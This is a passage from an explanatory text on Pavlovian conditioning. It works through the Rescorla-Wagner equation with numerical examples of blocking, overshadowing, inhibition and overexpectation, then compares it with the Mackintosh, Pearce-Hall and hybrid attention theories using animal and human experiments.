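A taste can also increase learning about the cue that accompanies it. In 1979 Kenneth Rusiniak, John Garcia and two colleagues gave rats water with an odour and made them ill some time after they drank it. The rats learned little about the odour when it was the only cue, but when the water also tasted of saccharin, they later strongly avoided the odour, even without the taste. Psychologists call this *potentiation*.

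Kamin's findings with light and noise suggest the opposite result. Taste is the stronger cue for illness, so the rats should have learned about it first and learned even less than usual about the odour. Two cues presented together therefore do not always compete, even when one is much stronger. However, potentiation is less reliable than the basic taste-illness effect, and some experiments with tastes and odours have produced ordinary overshadowing instead.

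Garcia's explanation was that a taste marks the odour as belonging to food, so the animal treats the odour as a possible sign of poison. This would help an animal recognise bad food before biting into it. Alternatively, the rat may connect the odour with the taste and the taste with illness, and then avoid the odour because it is a reminder of the taste. In 1980 Paula Durlach and Rescorla tested this by giving rats the taste without illness after training. The rats then avoided the odour less as well, as expected if their reaction to it depended partly on the taste.

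If Durlach and Rescorla are right, potentiation limits what experimenters can conclude from testing one cue alone. Two cues may compete for a direct connection with the outcome while the animal also connects them with each other. A strong reaction to the odour could then come from what the rat has learned about the taste, even if it has learned little about the direct connection between the odour and illness.

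## How does the Rescorla-Wagner model divide credit?

In May 1969 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner presented a new equation for Pavlovian learning at a conference at McMaster. Kamin was among the participants, according to Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*. The equation put a number on his idea that animals learn only from outcomes that surprise them, and Rescorla and Wagner published it three years later in *A Theory of Pavlovian Conditioning* (1972). It gives the change in a cue's associative strength on a single trial. For a cue X:

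ΔV(X) = α(X) × β × (λ − ΣV)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ΔV(X) | The change in the associative strength of X on this trial |
| α(X) | The salience of X, between 0 and 1 |
| β | A learning rate between 0 and 1 that depends on the outcome |
| λ | The most associative strength the outcome can support: larger for a stronger outcome, and zero when no outcome occurs |
| ΣV | The associative strengths of all the cues present, added together |

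The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between the outcome the animal receives and the outcome it expects from all the cues present. It is positive when the outcome is stronger than expected, zero when the outcome is as expected, and negative when the outcome is weaker than expected. The product αβ is the cue's learning rate, the fraction of the error added to the cue's associative strength on each trial.

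Suppose a single cue has a learning rate of 0.2 and λ is 1. On the first trial the error is 1, so the cue gains 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8 and the gain is 0.16. After n trials V is 1 − 0.8^n, so the learning curve rises steeply and then levels off.

Earlier theories produced the same curve for a single cue but, as Pearce and Bouton explain, compared λ with each cue's own strength. By that rule, a rat seeing a light for the first time has an error of 1 for the light whatever the noise predicts, so Kamin's blocked rats should have learned about the light normally. Rescorla and Wagner instead subtracted the combined strength of all the cues present from λ. Cues that appear together therefore share a single error, and what one already predicts reduces that error, leaving less for the others to gain.

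### Blocking in numbers

Suppose A and X each have a learning rate of 0.2, and a rat receives 16 A+ trials. A's strength reaches 1 − 0.8^16, or about 0.97. When X is then presented with A, the error is only about 0.03, and the two cues split it. After eight AX+ trials, X has a strength of about 0.014. In a rat with no earlier training, the error starts at 1 and X reaches about 0.49 in the same eight trials.

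The table gives the same calculation for shorter periods of training with A, alongside Kamin's results when A was a noise and X a light. A lower ratio means more fear.

| A+ trials | Error on the first AX+ trial | V of X after 8 AX+ trials | Kamin's ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.08 | Complete blocking |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.014 | 0.45 |

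The rate of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the equation does not specify how much associative strength it takes to stop a rat pressing a bar. The comparison therefore covers only the order of the results, which the equation gets right. The equation also explains why Kamin's rats learned about the light normally after he extinguished their fear of the noise. Without a shock, λ is zero, so the error is negative and A loses strength on every trial. When the shock returns, now with the light added, the error is close to 1 again.

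More compound training does not help the blocked cue catch up. On each AX+ trial the two cues together remove 40% of the remaining error, whether or not the rat was pretrained on A. The pretrained rat starts with a smaller error, so X gains less on every trial than it does in an untrained rat, by the same proportion each time. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, proves that for two cues with equal learning rates, the proportion of learning blocked is 1 − (1 − rate)^n, where n is the number of A+ trials. With 16 A+ trials the proportion is 97%, however many compound trials follow. This agrees with Kamin's finding that blocking was just as strong after 24 compound trials as after eight.

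The model fits the first compound trial less well. A new light has no associative strength, so adding it should leave the rat's expectation of shock unchanged, yet Kamin's rats pressed the lever more when it came on. X should also gain only 0.006 on that trial, compared with 0.2 in an untrained rat. Azorlosa and Cicala found blocking after a single compound trial, which fits this prediction, but Mackintosh found equal learning on that trial, which does not.

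### Overshadowing, and why a strong shock removed it

When both cues are new, they divide the same error from the start, each gaining in proportion to its salience. Suppose that A has a rate of 0.4 and X a rate of 0.1. A gains four times as much as X on every trial, so its total is always four times as large. Learning stops when the two add up to λ, with A at 80% of λ and X at 20%. In general:

final V of A = λ × α(A) ÷ (α(A) + α(X))

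If either cue were trained alone, it would eventually reach the whole of λ.

Kamin said he did not know how much a rat must learn about one cue before it stops learning about the other. The equation has no such threshold. Each cue slows learning about the other from the second trial onward, and even two equally salient cues end up with half of λ each. But on the first trial the error is λ whether a cue is presented alone or with another, so the equation does not explain the overshadowing that James and Wagner found after a single pairing.

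Kamin's rats stopped showing overshadowing when he used a 4 mA shock, and he attributed this to faster learning. Faster learning cannot explain the result in this model, because a larger β brings the cues to their final shares sooner without changing those shares. A larger λ might explain it. Siegel and Allan describe λ as proportional to the intensity of the outcome, so suppose it rises from 1 to 4. With the saliences above, the strong cue now ends at 3.2 and the weak one at 0.8. The strong cue ended at 0.8 with the mild shock, and in Kamin's experiment that cue, the light, almost stopped the rats' pressing. The faint noise should now do the same. The light's extra strength would not show, because a suppression ratio cannot fall below zero.

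If this explanation is right, the strong shock hides overshadowing without removing it. The faint noise would still have only a fifth of the strength it would have gained alone, and rats should lose their fear of it sooner when the shocks stop. Kamin's single test trial could not have detected that difference, so his result is consistent with both explanations.

### Changing the outcome

Unblocking follows from the same change in λ. After 16 trials with a 1 mA shock, A's associative strength is 0.97. If the shock becomes stronger when X appears and λ rises to 4, the error jumps to about 3, and X gains about 1.5 over eight trials. That is three times what X gains in an untrained rat with the mild shock, but Kamin's unblocked rats feared the light slightly less than his untrained ones did (suppression ratios of 0.14 and 0.05, where lower means more fear). The model fits better if λ rises only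 to 2, in which case X gains about 0.51. The equation doesn't determine how much λ should grow when the current quadruples, so an experimenter can usually choose a value that fits after seeing the results.

Weakening the outcome tests the model more strictly. Holland notes that researchers have also reduced the outcome from two deliveries of food to one when they added the new cue, X. The error is then negative, so X should acquire a negative strength and reduce the animal's expectation of food. When Dickinson, Hall and Mackintosh left out the second of two expected shocks, their rats should likewise have learned that the new cue signalled less shock, but they learned to fear it. No choice of values for λ makes the equation give that result, because any drop in λ makes the error negative.

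### Cues that are right only some of the time

The model treats the experimental chamber as a cue that is always present. This lets it quantify how the tone and the chamber compete in Rescorla's 1968 experiment.

We can divide the session into two-minute periods and treat each as a trial. If a shock comes in 40% of the periods without the tone, the chamber's associative strength settles around 0.4. If the chance of shock is also 40% during the tone, the chamber already predicts the shocks, and the tone's strength ends at zero. If the chance is 40% during the tone and zero otherwise, the chamber's strength ends at zero and the tone's at 0.4. As long as β is the same on all trials, the tone's strength ends at the chance of shock with the tone minus the chance without it. Rats with a 10% chance of shock during the tone and none outside it should therefore fear the tone more than rats with a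 40% chance throughout, as Rescorla's did.

This holds only after long training. In the first few trials both the tone and the chamber are new, so an accidental pairing with shock strengthens both, and the tone loses this strength later as the chamber comes to predict the shock. That might explain why Kremer's rats pressed less during a randomly timed cue. The theorist also chooses to divide time into two-minute periods, and a rat has no obvious way to tell where one empty trial ends and the next begins. Siegel and Allan note that the model is simple partly because it leaves out time.

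In one group of the 1968 relative validity experiment by Wagner and his colleagues, the outcome always followed AX and never followed BX. Once the prediction errors disappear in that group, the strengths of A and X must add up to 1, and those of B and X to 0. If the cues are equally salient, X gains or loses as much strength on each trial as the cue presented with it, so its strength is always the sum of A's and B's. The only values that meet all these conditions are 2/3 for A, −1/3 for B and 1/3 for X.

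In the other group, the outcome followed each compound half the time. If β is the same with and without the outcome, each compound settles around 1/2, and X again ends at 1/3. The equation then predicts no difference between the groups, contrary to what Wagner and his colleagues found in this experiment, which did much to inspire the model. The model reproduces their result only with the extra assumption that an animal learns faster from an outcome than from its absence. Rescorla and Wagner allowed for this by letting β differ between the two. If β is twice as large when the outcome occurs, the compounds in the second group settle around 2/3 and X ends at 4/9, which is more than 1/3.

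### Cues with negative strength

Pavlov discovered an effect that corresponds to B's value of −1/3. He mixed trials in which food followed a cue with trials in which the same cue appeared together with a second cue and no food followed. The dog kept salivating to the first cue, but the second cue came to suppress salivation. Psychologists call this *conditioned inhibition*.

Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, derives conditioned inhibition from the equation. A+ trials bring the strength of A close to λ. On AB– trials no outcome occurs, so the error (0 minus the combined strength of A and B) is negative and both cues lose strength. A regains strength on A+ trials, but B is never reinforced, so its strength falls below zero. With enough training, A approaches λ and B approaches −λ, so their combined strength on AB– trials approaches zero.

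This explains the two signs researchers use to recognise an inhibitor. It reduces responding to other cues, because its negative strength subtracts from theirs, and animals are slow to learn about it if it later signals the outcome. At a learning rate of 0.2, a cue that starts at −1 is still slightly below zero after three pairings with the outcome, while a new cue would have reached 0.49.

An inhibitor should also increase what an animal learns about a cue presented with it, because it makes the outcome more surprising. Rescorla tested this with pigeons that pecked at lighted signals for grain. He followed each of two visual cues, A and B, immediately with grain, except when the cue appeared with a noise, so the noise became an inhibitor. He then presented B alone and A with the noise, and followed both with delayed grain, which is less effective.

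Suppose the delayed grain lowers λ from 1 to 0.6. B predicts more than this, so it should fall to 0.6. A and the noise start at 1 and −1, so together they predict nothing and the error is 0.6. If they share this error equally, A rises to 1.3, even though its outcome has become worse. As predicted, the pigeons responded less to B and more to A with the noise during this training, and afterwards they responded more to A alone than to B. Rescorla calls the effect *superconditioning*. The pigeons would also have responded more to A than to B if A had merely kept its old strength while B lost some, but either way, the same grain affected the two cues differently.

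### Losing strength while the outcome continues

In the Rescorla-Wagner model, two cues that each predict the whole outcome, with a value of 1, predict 2 when they appear together. If the animal receives the usual outcome, the error is 1 − 2, or −1. If both cues have the same learning rate, their values fall from 1 toward 0.5, even though the outcome has followed each cue on every trial. This effect is called *overexpectation*. The contiguity view can't explain it, because on that view further pairings should maintain or strengthen what the animal has learned. Rescorla lists overexpectation among the phenomena that models of this kind predicted before anyone had observed them.

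Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (2001) tested it in 96 thirsty rats. The cues were a noise, a tone and a train of clicks, each lasting ten seconds. All the rats first had six A+ trials, six X+ trials and six presentations of B without shock. The next 18 trials differed by group.

| Group | Second phase | Predicted V of X, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overexpectation | AX+ | Falls toward 0.5 |
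| Control 1 | BX+ | Stays at 1 |
| Control 2 | X+ | Stays at 1 |
| Control 3 | B+ | Stays at 1 |

In the test, the experimenters waited until a rat had been licking a water tube for five seconds, turned on X, and timed how long the rat took to lick for another five seconds, which takes longer if the rat is frightened. The overexpectation group was less afraid of X than any of the controls. The first control group also went from a compound in training to X alone in the test, so that change cannot explain the loss of fear. The second control group received just as many shocks, so getting used to the shocks cannot explain it either.

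Control 3 is the most important comparison because these rats did not encounter X in the second phase, so their fear of it reflects only the first six pairings. X lost strength only if the overexpectation group showed less fear than they did. This difference was not statistically significant in the simplest analysis, but it became significant once the researchers adjusted for how slowly each rat drank before X came on, a reasonable correction for general nervousness.

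The case for a real loss therefore depends partly on other experiments. Lattal and Nakajima, in *Overexpectation in appetitive pavlovian and instrumental conditioning*, trained rats with a light and two sounds, each followed by food. The rats responded about equally to the two sounds. After trials in which the light and one sound were presented together, still followed by food, they responded much less to that sound than to the other. Kehoe and White (2004), in *Overexpectation*, found the same loss in rabbits, which responded less to the separate cues even as they responded strongly to the cues together. However, Blaisdell and colleagues cite one 1974 study that failed to find the effect, and they think their own rats had kept the connection between X and shock without acting on it.

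### The same rule in engineering

In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a way to adjust an electronic device until its output matches a target. Their rule changes the weight on each active input in proportion to the difference between the target and the sum of the weighted inputs. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out in 1981 that this is the Rescorla-Wagner equation, with cues as inputs and associative strengths as weights. Engineers call it the *delta rule* or the least mean squares rule. Qiao shows that one type of attention layer in language models also uses this rule.

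The rule reduces the squared error, (λ − ΣV)². On each trial it changes the strength of every cue present in the direction that makes this error smaller, and it stops when the error reaches zero. For AX+ trials alone, any two strengths that add up to λ predict the outcome perfectly, so the trials do not determine how credit should be divided. In overshadowing, the division depends on salience, because the more salient cue gains strength faster and has a larger share when the error reaches zero. In blocking, it depends on the order of training, because A keeps the strength it gained before X was introduced.

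The rule also never revisits earlier trials. If AX+ trials come first and A+ trials later, X is absent while A's strength rises, so X's strength doesn't change. Qiao contrasts this with a method that refits all past trials together, which would lower X's strength after the A+ trials because A alone now accounts for the outcome.

Psychologists have also applied the rule to human judgments. In a 1988 study that Siegel and Allan describe, Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower asked people to diagnose imaginary patients with one of two diseases, one common and one rare. One symptom was equally likely to indicate either disease, but people who saw it chose the rare disease more often. A simple network using the delta rule produced the same error. In the network, symptoms compete to predict each disease, so a symptom's weight depends on the other symptoms as well as on how often the disease accompanies it.

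### Where the model fails

In *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, Miller, Barnet and Grahame (1995) review the model's successes and failures, and call it the most influential theory of associative learning to come out of animal research in 25 years. Rescorla himself writes that it is oversimplified and "demonstrably incorrect in many ways". For example, it fails to predict the result of Pearce's 2012 experiment, in which pigeons responded more to a blocked cue than to one whose accompanying cues signalled whether the outcome would occur.

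The Rescorla-Wagner model also fails to explain *latent inhibition*. In 1959 Lubow and Moore found that if they repeatedly presented a cue with nothing after it, animals later learned about it much more slowly when it signalled an outcome. In the equation, a new cue followed by nothing has V and λ both at zero, so there is no error and nothing changes. The model therefore predicts that a rat will learn about a sound it has heard a hundred times as quickly as about one it has never heard.

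Pearce and Bouton note that Rescorla and Wagner recognised that exposure might lower α but never formally specified how. In practice, α is fixed by the cue's intensity. Letting α fall with exposure would not fully explain latent inhibition, which is weaker when an animal is exposed to the cue in one place and conditioned with it in another. If exposure only lowered α, a sound that had become less salient should remain so when the animal moves to a different box.

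The model also treats extinction as erasure. When the cue is presented without the outcome, V falls back to zero, and the model then treats the cue the same as one the animal has never learned about. But Pavlov knew that an extinguished response returns quickly with retraining and can return without it, for instance after time has passed. Rescorla describes two other ways to bring it back: giving the animal the outcome by itself, which Pavlov had also reported, or presenting the cue in a new place.

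He found in his own experiments that the learning survives even when the animal's behaviour doesn't show it. He trained rats to expect food after cue B, and presented another cue, C, without food. He then presented both without food for 28 days, eight times a day. After about the tenth day the rats responded equally little to B and C. But when he added each to a third cue, A, that still signalled food, B greatly increased the rats' response and C did not.

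A small remainder of B's strength cannot explain this. Even at a learning rate of 0.02, a tenth of the one used above, B would have kept only about 1% of its strength after so many presentations. In another of Rescorla's experiments, rats learned that some cues signalled pellets and others sugar water, and then one of these foods made them ill. They responded less to cues for that food than to cues for the other, and extinguishing the cues beforehand did not reduce this difference. The rats still knew which food each extinguished cue had signalled. V is a single number and would not record which food a cue signalled, even before extinction.

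The last problem is with the summed error itself. If two equally salient cues share one error, they must gain or lose the same amount when they appear together. It is hard to check this by testing each cue alone, because a gain from 0 to 0.2 may affect behaviour very differently from a gain from 0.8 to 1. Rescorla got around this in experiments published in 2000. He trained A and C as good predictors of the outcome and B and D as inhibitors, and then gave the animals AB+ trials, leaving C and D untreated. He then tested A with D and B with C. Each test compound contained one predictor and one inhibitor, so the two were equal before the AB+ trials. If A and B had gained equally, the animals should have responded equally to both compounds.

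The animals responded more to BC, so B had gained more than A. When no outcome followed AB, A lost more than B. In both cases, the cue that changed more was the one whose own prediction was further from what happened. Rescorla suggested that an animal uses two errors, one from the combined prediction of all the cues and one from each cue's own prediction.

This partly restores the older theories that the model had replaced. In blocking, when X joins a well-trained A, the summed error is almost zero but X's own error is as large as it can be. If the animal learned from the two errors added together, X would gain a good deal on every compound trial and blocking would fade with training. The blocking Kamin observed did not fade over 24 trials, so in his procedure the summed error must have had most of the influence or limited how much X's own error could contribute.

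## Do animals also learn which cues deserve attention?

Animals learn slowly about a cue they have often met with nothing after it. This effect, called latent inhibition, is hard to explain with a fixed learning rate. Several theorists therefore proposed that a cue's *associability*, or how readily animals learn about it, depends on experience. In 1975 Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals come to attend to the cues that best predict an outcome. Five years later Pearce and Hall proposed almost the opposite, that animals attend to cues whose consequences they cannot yet predict. Both theories explain blocking, and each is supported by evidence that is hard to explain with the other.

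### A cue that leads to nothing

One visible sign of a rat's attention is that it turns toward things. Sosa and Treviño describe a study by Kaye and Pearce in which untrained rats reared up at a light when it came on, or touched the bulb with their snouts or paws. They did this less as the light kept coming on with nothing after it, and more when food followed it. Holland found the same pattern with sounds, which made rats startle or jerk their heads. So repeating a cue with nothing after it, which slows later learning about the cue, also makes rats react to it less. This supports an attentional explanation of latent inhibition with evidence other than the speed of learning.

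Any such explanation has to deal with the fact that latent inhibition is weaker when the animal later learns about the cue in a different place. In 1978 Wagner suggested that an animal comes to expect the cue itself in the place where it usually occurs, and that an expected cue is as ineffective as an expected shock:

associability = salience × (1 − how strongly the surroundings predict the cue)

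If the box predicts a tone at 90% of the maximum, the animal learns about the tone at a tenth of the original rate. In a new box, the tone is surprising again. But Wagner kept the Rescorla-Wagner rule for the outcome, so his model still cannot explain why reducing the outcome can cause unblocking.

Killcross and Balleine found that rats that had met a cue while hungry were later slow to learn that it signalled food, and rats that had met it while thirsty were slow to learn that it signalled water. If the rats had simply stopped noticing the cue, their earlier hunger or thirst should not have mattered. Hall and Rodriguez suggest an explanation that needs no change in attention. A new cue may make an animal expect something important to follow, and when nothing does, the animal learns an inhibition that slows later conditioning. Latent inhibition is therefore good evidence against a fixed learning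 rate that depends only on the cue's intensity, but weaker evidence for any one theory of attention.

### Attention to the best predictor

Mackintosh went back to the older idea that each cue learns from its own error. Leaving out the learning rate for the outcome, his equation for a cue X is:

ΔV(X) = α(X) × (λ − V(X))

Here α(X) is the attention the animal pays to X. For a new cue, α depends only on intensity. After each trial, α(X) rises if X predicted the outcome better than all the other cues present, and falls if it predicted the outcome no better. The second part of this rule explains latent inhibition. When nothing follows a tone, the tone predicts this no better than the box does, so the animal pays less attention to the tone.

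Mackintosh specified the direction of these changes but not their size. *The mathematics behind MAC1975* gives one way to calculate it, in which the change is proportional to the difference between two errors:

change in α(X) = θ × (|λ − V of the other cues| − |λ − V(X)|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of an error counts, and θ controls how fast attention changes. The table applies this to blocking in a rat that has already fully learned about A. The outcome has a λ of 1, α(X) starts at 0.2, and θ is also 0.2.

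| AX+ trial | α(X) | X's own error | Gain | V(X) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |

On the first trial, X gains as much as it would in an untrained rat, because X's error is 1 whatever A predicts and the rat has had no chance to learn that X is redundant. After the trial, A's error is 0 and X's is 0.8, so α(X) falls by 0.16, and one more trial reduces it to zero. In an untrained rat with two equally noticeable cues, neither predicts better than the other, so α stays at 0.2 under this formula and X reaches 0.83 in eight trials. X's small initial gain matches Kamin's finding that the slight learning about a blocked light came from the first compound trial.

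However, this formula leaves attention unchanged when the two errors are equal, whereas Mackintosh's own rule reduced it. When a tone leads to nothing, its error equals that of its surroundings on every trial, so this version no longer predicts latent inhibition.

### Attention to the cue that still needs learning about

Pearce and Hall start from the assumption that an animal can process only a few things at once and shouldn't waste this capacity on cues it already understands. In their model, associability is the size of the summed prediction error on the previous trial with the cue:

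α(X) on this trial = |λ − ΣV| on the previous trial

ΔV(X) = S(X) × α(X) × λ

S(X) stands for the cue's intensity. The second equation contains λ itself where the Rescorla-Wagner equation has the prediction error, so an expected shock is as effective as a surprising one. Learning slows only because the cue loses associability. Suppose that S is 0.2, λ is 1, and a new cue starts with an α of 1. (The original model leaves this starting value open.)

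| Trial | V before the trial | α | Gain | Error, which becomes α on the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.6 |

After the third trial V is 0.56. Once V reaches 1, the error and α are both zero. The animal still responds to the cue but learns nothing more about it until a surprising outcome follows. If the shock fails to occur on even one trial, the error is |0 − 1| and α returns to 1.

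In blocking, X has its normal starting α on the first AX+ trial, so the animal learns about it. But because A already predicts the shock, the summed error on that trial is zero, so α(X) is zero from the second trial on. Learning follows the same course in Mackintosh's theory, but there the animal ignores X because A is a better predictor, while here it stops processing both cues because neither needs any more learning.

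The original equation makes latent inhibition far too fast. One presentation of a new cue with nothing after it produces no error, so α falls from its starting value to zero at once. Pearce, Kaye and Hall later made associability depend on earlier trials as well. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a program for simulating models of conditioning, give the revised rule as:

new α = γ × |summed error| + (1 − γ) × old α

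With γ at 0.1, ten presentations without an outcome bring α down from 1 to about 0.35.

### Slow learning about a reliable cue

Hall and Pearce tested both theories in 1979. Some rats learned that a tone signalled a weak shock, while others learned the same about a light. The tone then signalled a stronger shock for all of them. The rats first trained with the tone learned about the stronger shock more slowly than those trained with the light. On Mackintosh's theory, they should have been attending closely to the tone, and in the Rescorla-Wagner model they should at least have had a head start. Bolles and Sigmundi found the same pattern when they measured how long rats kept still during the cue instead of how much they stopped pressing a lever.

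This experiment led Pearce and Hall to an odd prediction. If the rats were slow because the tone no longer surprised them, a few tones without any shock should help them learn that the tone signals a strong one. They gave one group two such tones just before the strong shocks began, and these rats learned as quickly as the rats trained with the light. There are other possible explanations for the original slowness. For example, the rats' memory that the tone meant a weak shock might have interfered with the new learning. But it is less obvious why two tones without shock would then have sped up learning.

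### When the outcome gets smaller

Both attentional theories can also explain why Dickinson, Hall and Mackintosh's rats learned to fear a new cue when the experimenters left out an expected second shock. In Mackintosh's theory, omitting the shock makes the old cue a less accurate predictor, so the new cue is not as poor a predictor by comparison and keeps more of its associability. The new cue's own error is still positive because one shock still occurs and the cue does not yet predict it.

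In Pearce and Hall's account, the missing second shock surprises the rat and keeps α for the new cue above zero. On the next trial, the rat can therefore connect the new cue with the first shock, which still occurs. The rat may also learn that the new cue signals the absence of the second shock, which would reduce its fear. Pearce and Hall assume that the first shock has more influence because it comes closer to the cue.

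This explanation works only if the two shocks count as separate events. In the revised model that Fixman and colleagues simulate, a single λ stands for the whole outcome, and an outcome smaller than expected produces only inhibitory learning. The surprise would raise associability, but the animal would then learn that the new cue signals less shock.

The 1977 experiment, in which a surprising extra shock increased learning only on the next trial, more directly supports the idea that both theories share. Pearce and Hall conclude that any successful theory must let the result of one trial change how readily an animal learns about a cue on the next.

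### Learned predictiveness

Most of the support for Mackintosh's view now comes from experiments on people. In a typical experiment, participants first learn that some cues reliably indicate which outcome will follow and that other cues, shown alongside them, do not. The experimenter then shows a previously reliable cue together with a previously unreliable one, followed by a new outcome. Both cues predict the new outcome equally well, but people learn more about the one that was reliable before. Psychologists call this *learned predictiveness*.

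*Attention and associative learning in humans* (Le Pelley, Mitchell and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 143 articles and found a great deal of evidence for this principle. People also look longer at cues that were reliable, and attend more to cues for more valuable outcomes. Some of this attention is deliberate, but some is automatic. The review found much less evidence that uncertainty increases attention in people.

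One study reproduced Hall and Pearce's result in humans. Participants were slow to learn that a cue for a moderate outcome now signalled a larger one, unless the cue had sometimes appeared without the outcome between the two stages of training. But *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* reports that a similar study did not find the effect, and that unpublished attempts to replicate it also failed.

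Studies of eye movements give more support to Pearce and Hall's idea. In an experiment by Pearson and colleagues, which Sosa and Treviño describe, people tried to look at a target while a distracting cue was on the screen. A distractor that sometimes signalled a reward and sometimes none drew their eyes more than one that always signalled a modest reward, even when the consistent one was worth more on average. *Attentional Bias for Uncertain Cues of Shock in Human Fear Conditioning* reports that how often a cue first caught the eye depended only on how strongly it was associated with shock, while how long it held the eye also depended on how uncertain the shock was. Predictiveness and uncertainty may therefore affect different stages of attention.

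People can learn that a cue predicts something without coming to look at it more. In *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness*, Eatherington and Haselgrove (2022) showed people groups of three stimuli: a target, a stimulus that always went with it, and one that did not. They always learned these relationships well, but came to look more at the reliable stimulus only under some conditions. This counts against any theory in which attention simply follows relative associative strength, including Mackintosh's.

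### Is a blocked cue harder to learn about afterwards?

If animals learn to ignore a blocked cue, they should have trouble learning about it later, even when it signals something new. The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts no such trouble, because blocking doesn't change the cue's learning rate.

Psychologists at Indiana University tested this with 40 students who learned to diagnose imaginary patients. The students first learned that symptom A indicated disease 1, then that A and B together did too, so A blocked B. Next they learned that A, B and a new symptom, C, together indicated disease 2. For comparison, they learned that symptom D, which already indicated disease 3, indicated disease 4 when it appeared with two new symptoms, E and F. Finally, they diagnosed patients who had B and either E or F. They chose disease 4 in 58% of cases and disease 2 in 22.5%, so they had learned less about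 B than about E and F.

B was familiar and E and F were new, so the experimenters ran a second study with a control symptom that students had seen just as often as B, but without a diagnosis. The students still preferred the disease paired with the control symptom, by 55% to 24%. Familiarity therefore cannot account for most of the effect, and the result favours Mackintosh's theory. In the original Pearce-Hall model, B's disadvantage should be brief, because all the cues in a compound have the same associability after one surprising trial.

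Experiments with rats have given conflicting results. In 1971 Mackintosh and Turner found that rats, too, were slow to learn about a blocked cue when the shock later changed. But Jones and Haselgrove's rats solved a later problem more readily when the solution depended on a blocked cue than on a comparison cue. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that blocking always teaches an animal to ignore the redundant cue.

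### Models that combine the two

Evidence supports both principles, so some theorists have combined them. In 2010 Pearce and Mackintosh themselves proposed a model that gives each cue two kinds of associability, one that grows with the cue's success as a predictor and another that grows with surprise. The rate of learning depends on the product of the two.

Mike Le Pelley had published a similar model in 2004. He suggested that Mackintosh's kind of attention selects which of the available cues an animal learns about, while Pearce and Hall's kind sets the speed of learning according to the cue's history. His equation also multiplies the cue's own error by the summed error. This may explain why, in Rescorla's compound experiments, the cue whose own prediction was further from the outcome changed more. The animal learns faster about a cue with a larger error of its own than about its companion,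 but when the compound already predicts the outcome, the summed error and therefore the product are zero, so blocking persists however long training continues. However, the model also implies that an animal should learn nothing about a blocked cue even on the first compound trial, contrary to Mackintosh's result.

Esber and Haselgrove explained both principles with a single quantity. In their model, a cue's learned salience is the sum of its associations with every important event that has followed it, including the absence of an expected outcome. Suppose food follows a cue only some of the time, and the animal has built up an association of 0.9 with food and 0.4 with its absence. The animal's prediction of food depends on the difference, 0.5, but its attention to the cue depends on the sum, 1.3. A cue that food always follows might reach 1.0 on both measures. In the model, animals therefore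 attend to good predictors and, at least for a while, even more to uncertain ones. To explain latent inhibition, Esber and Haselgrove borrowed Wagner's idea and subtracted salience from a cue that the surroundings predict.

Fixman and colleagues put several of these models through the same simulated experiments. In one, a cue and an outcome occurred independently of each other. Animals later learn about such a cue more slowly than about a cue they have encountered without any outcome, an effect called *learned irrelevance*. The table shows which models reproduced each of three kinds of slow learning.

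| Model | After exposure with no outcome | Slower still if the outcome was unrelated | After pairing with a weak shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce, Kaye and Hall | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extended version of Mackintosh's model | No | Yes | No |
| Le Pelley's hybrid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MLAB | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MLAB is the researchers' own addition to the Rescorla-Wagner model. In it, a cue's learning rate decays with each exposure, but a surprising outcome counteracts the decay if the cue already has some predictive value. Its success shows that, at least in these cases, one changing rate can replace two.

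None of the simulated models explained the result of a 2025 experiment by Haselgrove and colleagues. People learned faster about a familiar cue than about a new one when the other stimuli around it kept changing, but more slowly when those stimuli kept repeating. Le Pelley's model could produce faster learning about the familiar cue only with a parameter value outside the permitted range, and then it did so in both conditions.

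Fixman and colleagues did not simulate Esber and Haselgrove's model. Sosa and Treviño prefer it because it outperformed its predecessors in another simulation study. In experiments by Treviño and colleagues, mice had to tell visual cues apart to swim to a hidden platform. Two groups had the same problems in opposite orders. The mice that started with hard problems reached a higher peak performance, but only those that started with easy ones did better than chance when the cues were very similar. A model with both fixed and learned salience fitted the results better than simpler models, even with a penalty for its extra complexity. Le Pelley and colleagues, however, doubt that hybrid models are necessary to explain human data. They think attention to a cue may depend mostly on how strongly a person associates it with significant outcomes.

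### Where the theories pick different winners

For ordinary blocking the theories agree that the older cue wins. They differ in the following cases.

| Situation | Rescorla-Wagner | Mackintosh (1975) | Pearce-Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial on which X joins a fully trained A | X gains almost nothing | X gains the normal amount | X gains the normal amount |
| The outcome shrinks when X joins A | X predicts less of the outcome | X can come to predict the outcome | X can come to predict the outcome |
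| A strong and a weak cue, both new | Each ends lower than it would alone | The strong cue reaches its full strength | Each ends lower than it would alone |
| Two fully trained cues appear together before the usual outcome | Both lose strength | Neither loses strength | Both lose strength |
| A once-reliable and a once-unreliable cue signal a new outcome together | They share credit equally | The reliable cue wins | The unreliable cue starts ahead |

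The overexpectation experiments count against Mackintosh in the fourth case. When two cues each predict the whole outcome, neither has an error of its own, so his equation doesn't predict the drop in responding to them. He has some support in the third case. Pearce and Hall cite a 1976 study of his in which a much stronger cue overshadowed a weaker one but was not itself overshadowed. They considered making associability in their model depend on the best single predictor instead of the sum, but kept the sum because the change would also rule out overshadowing between equally strong cues, which sometimes occurs.

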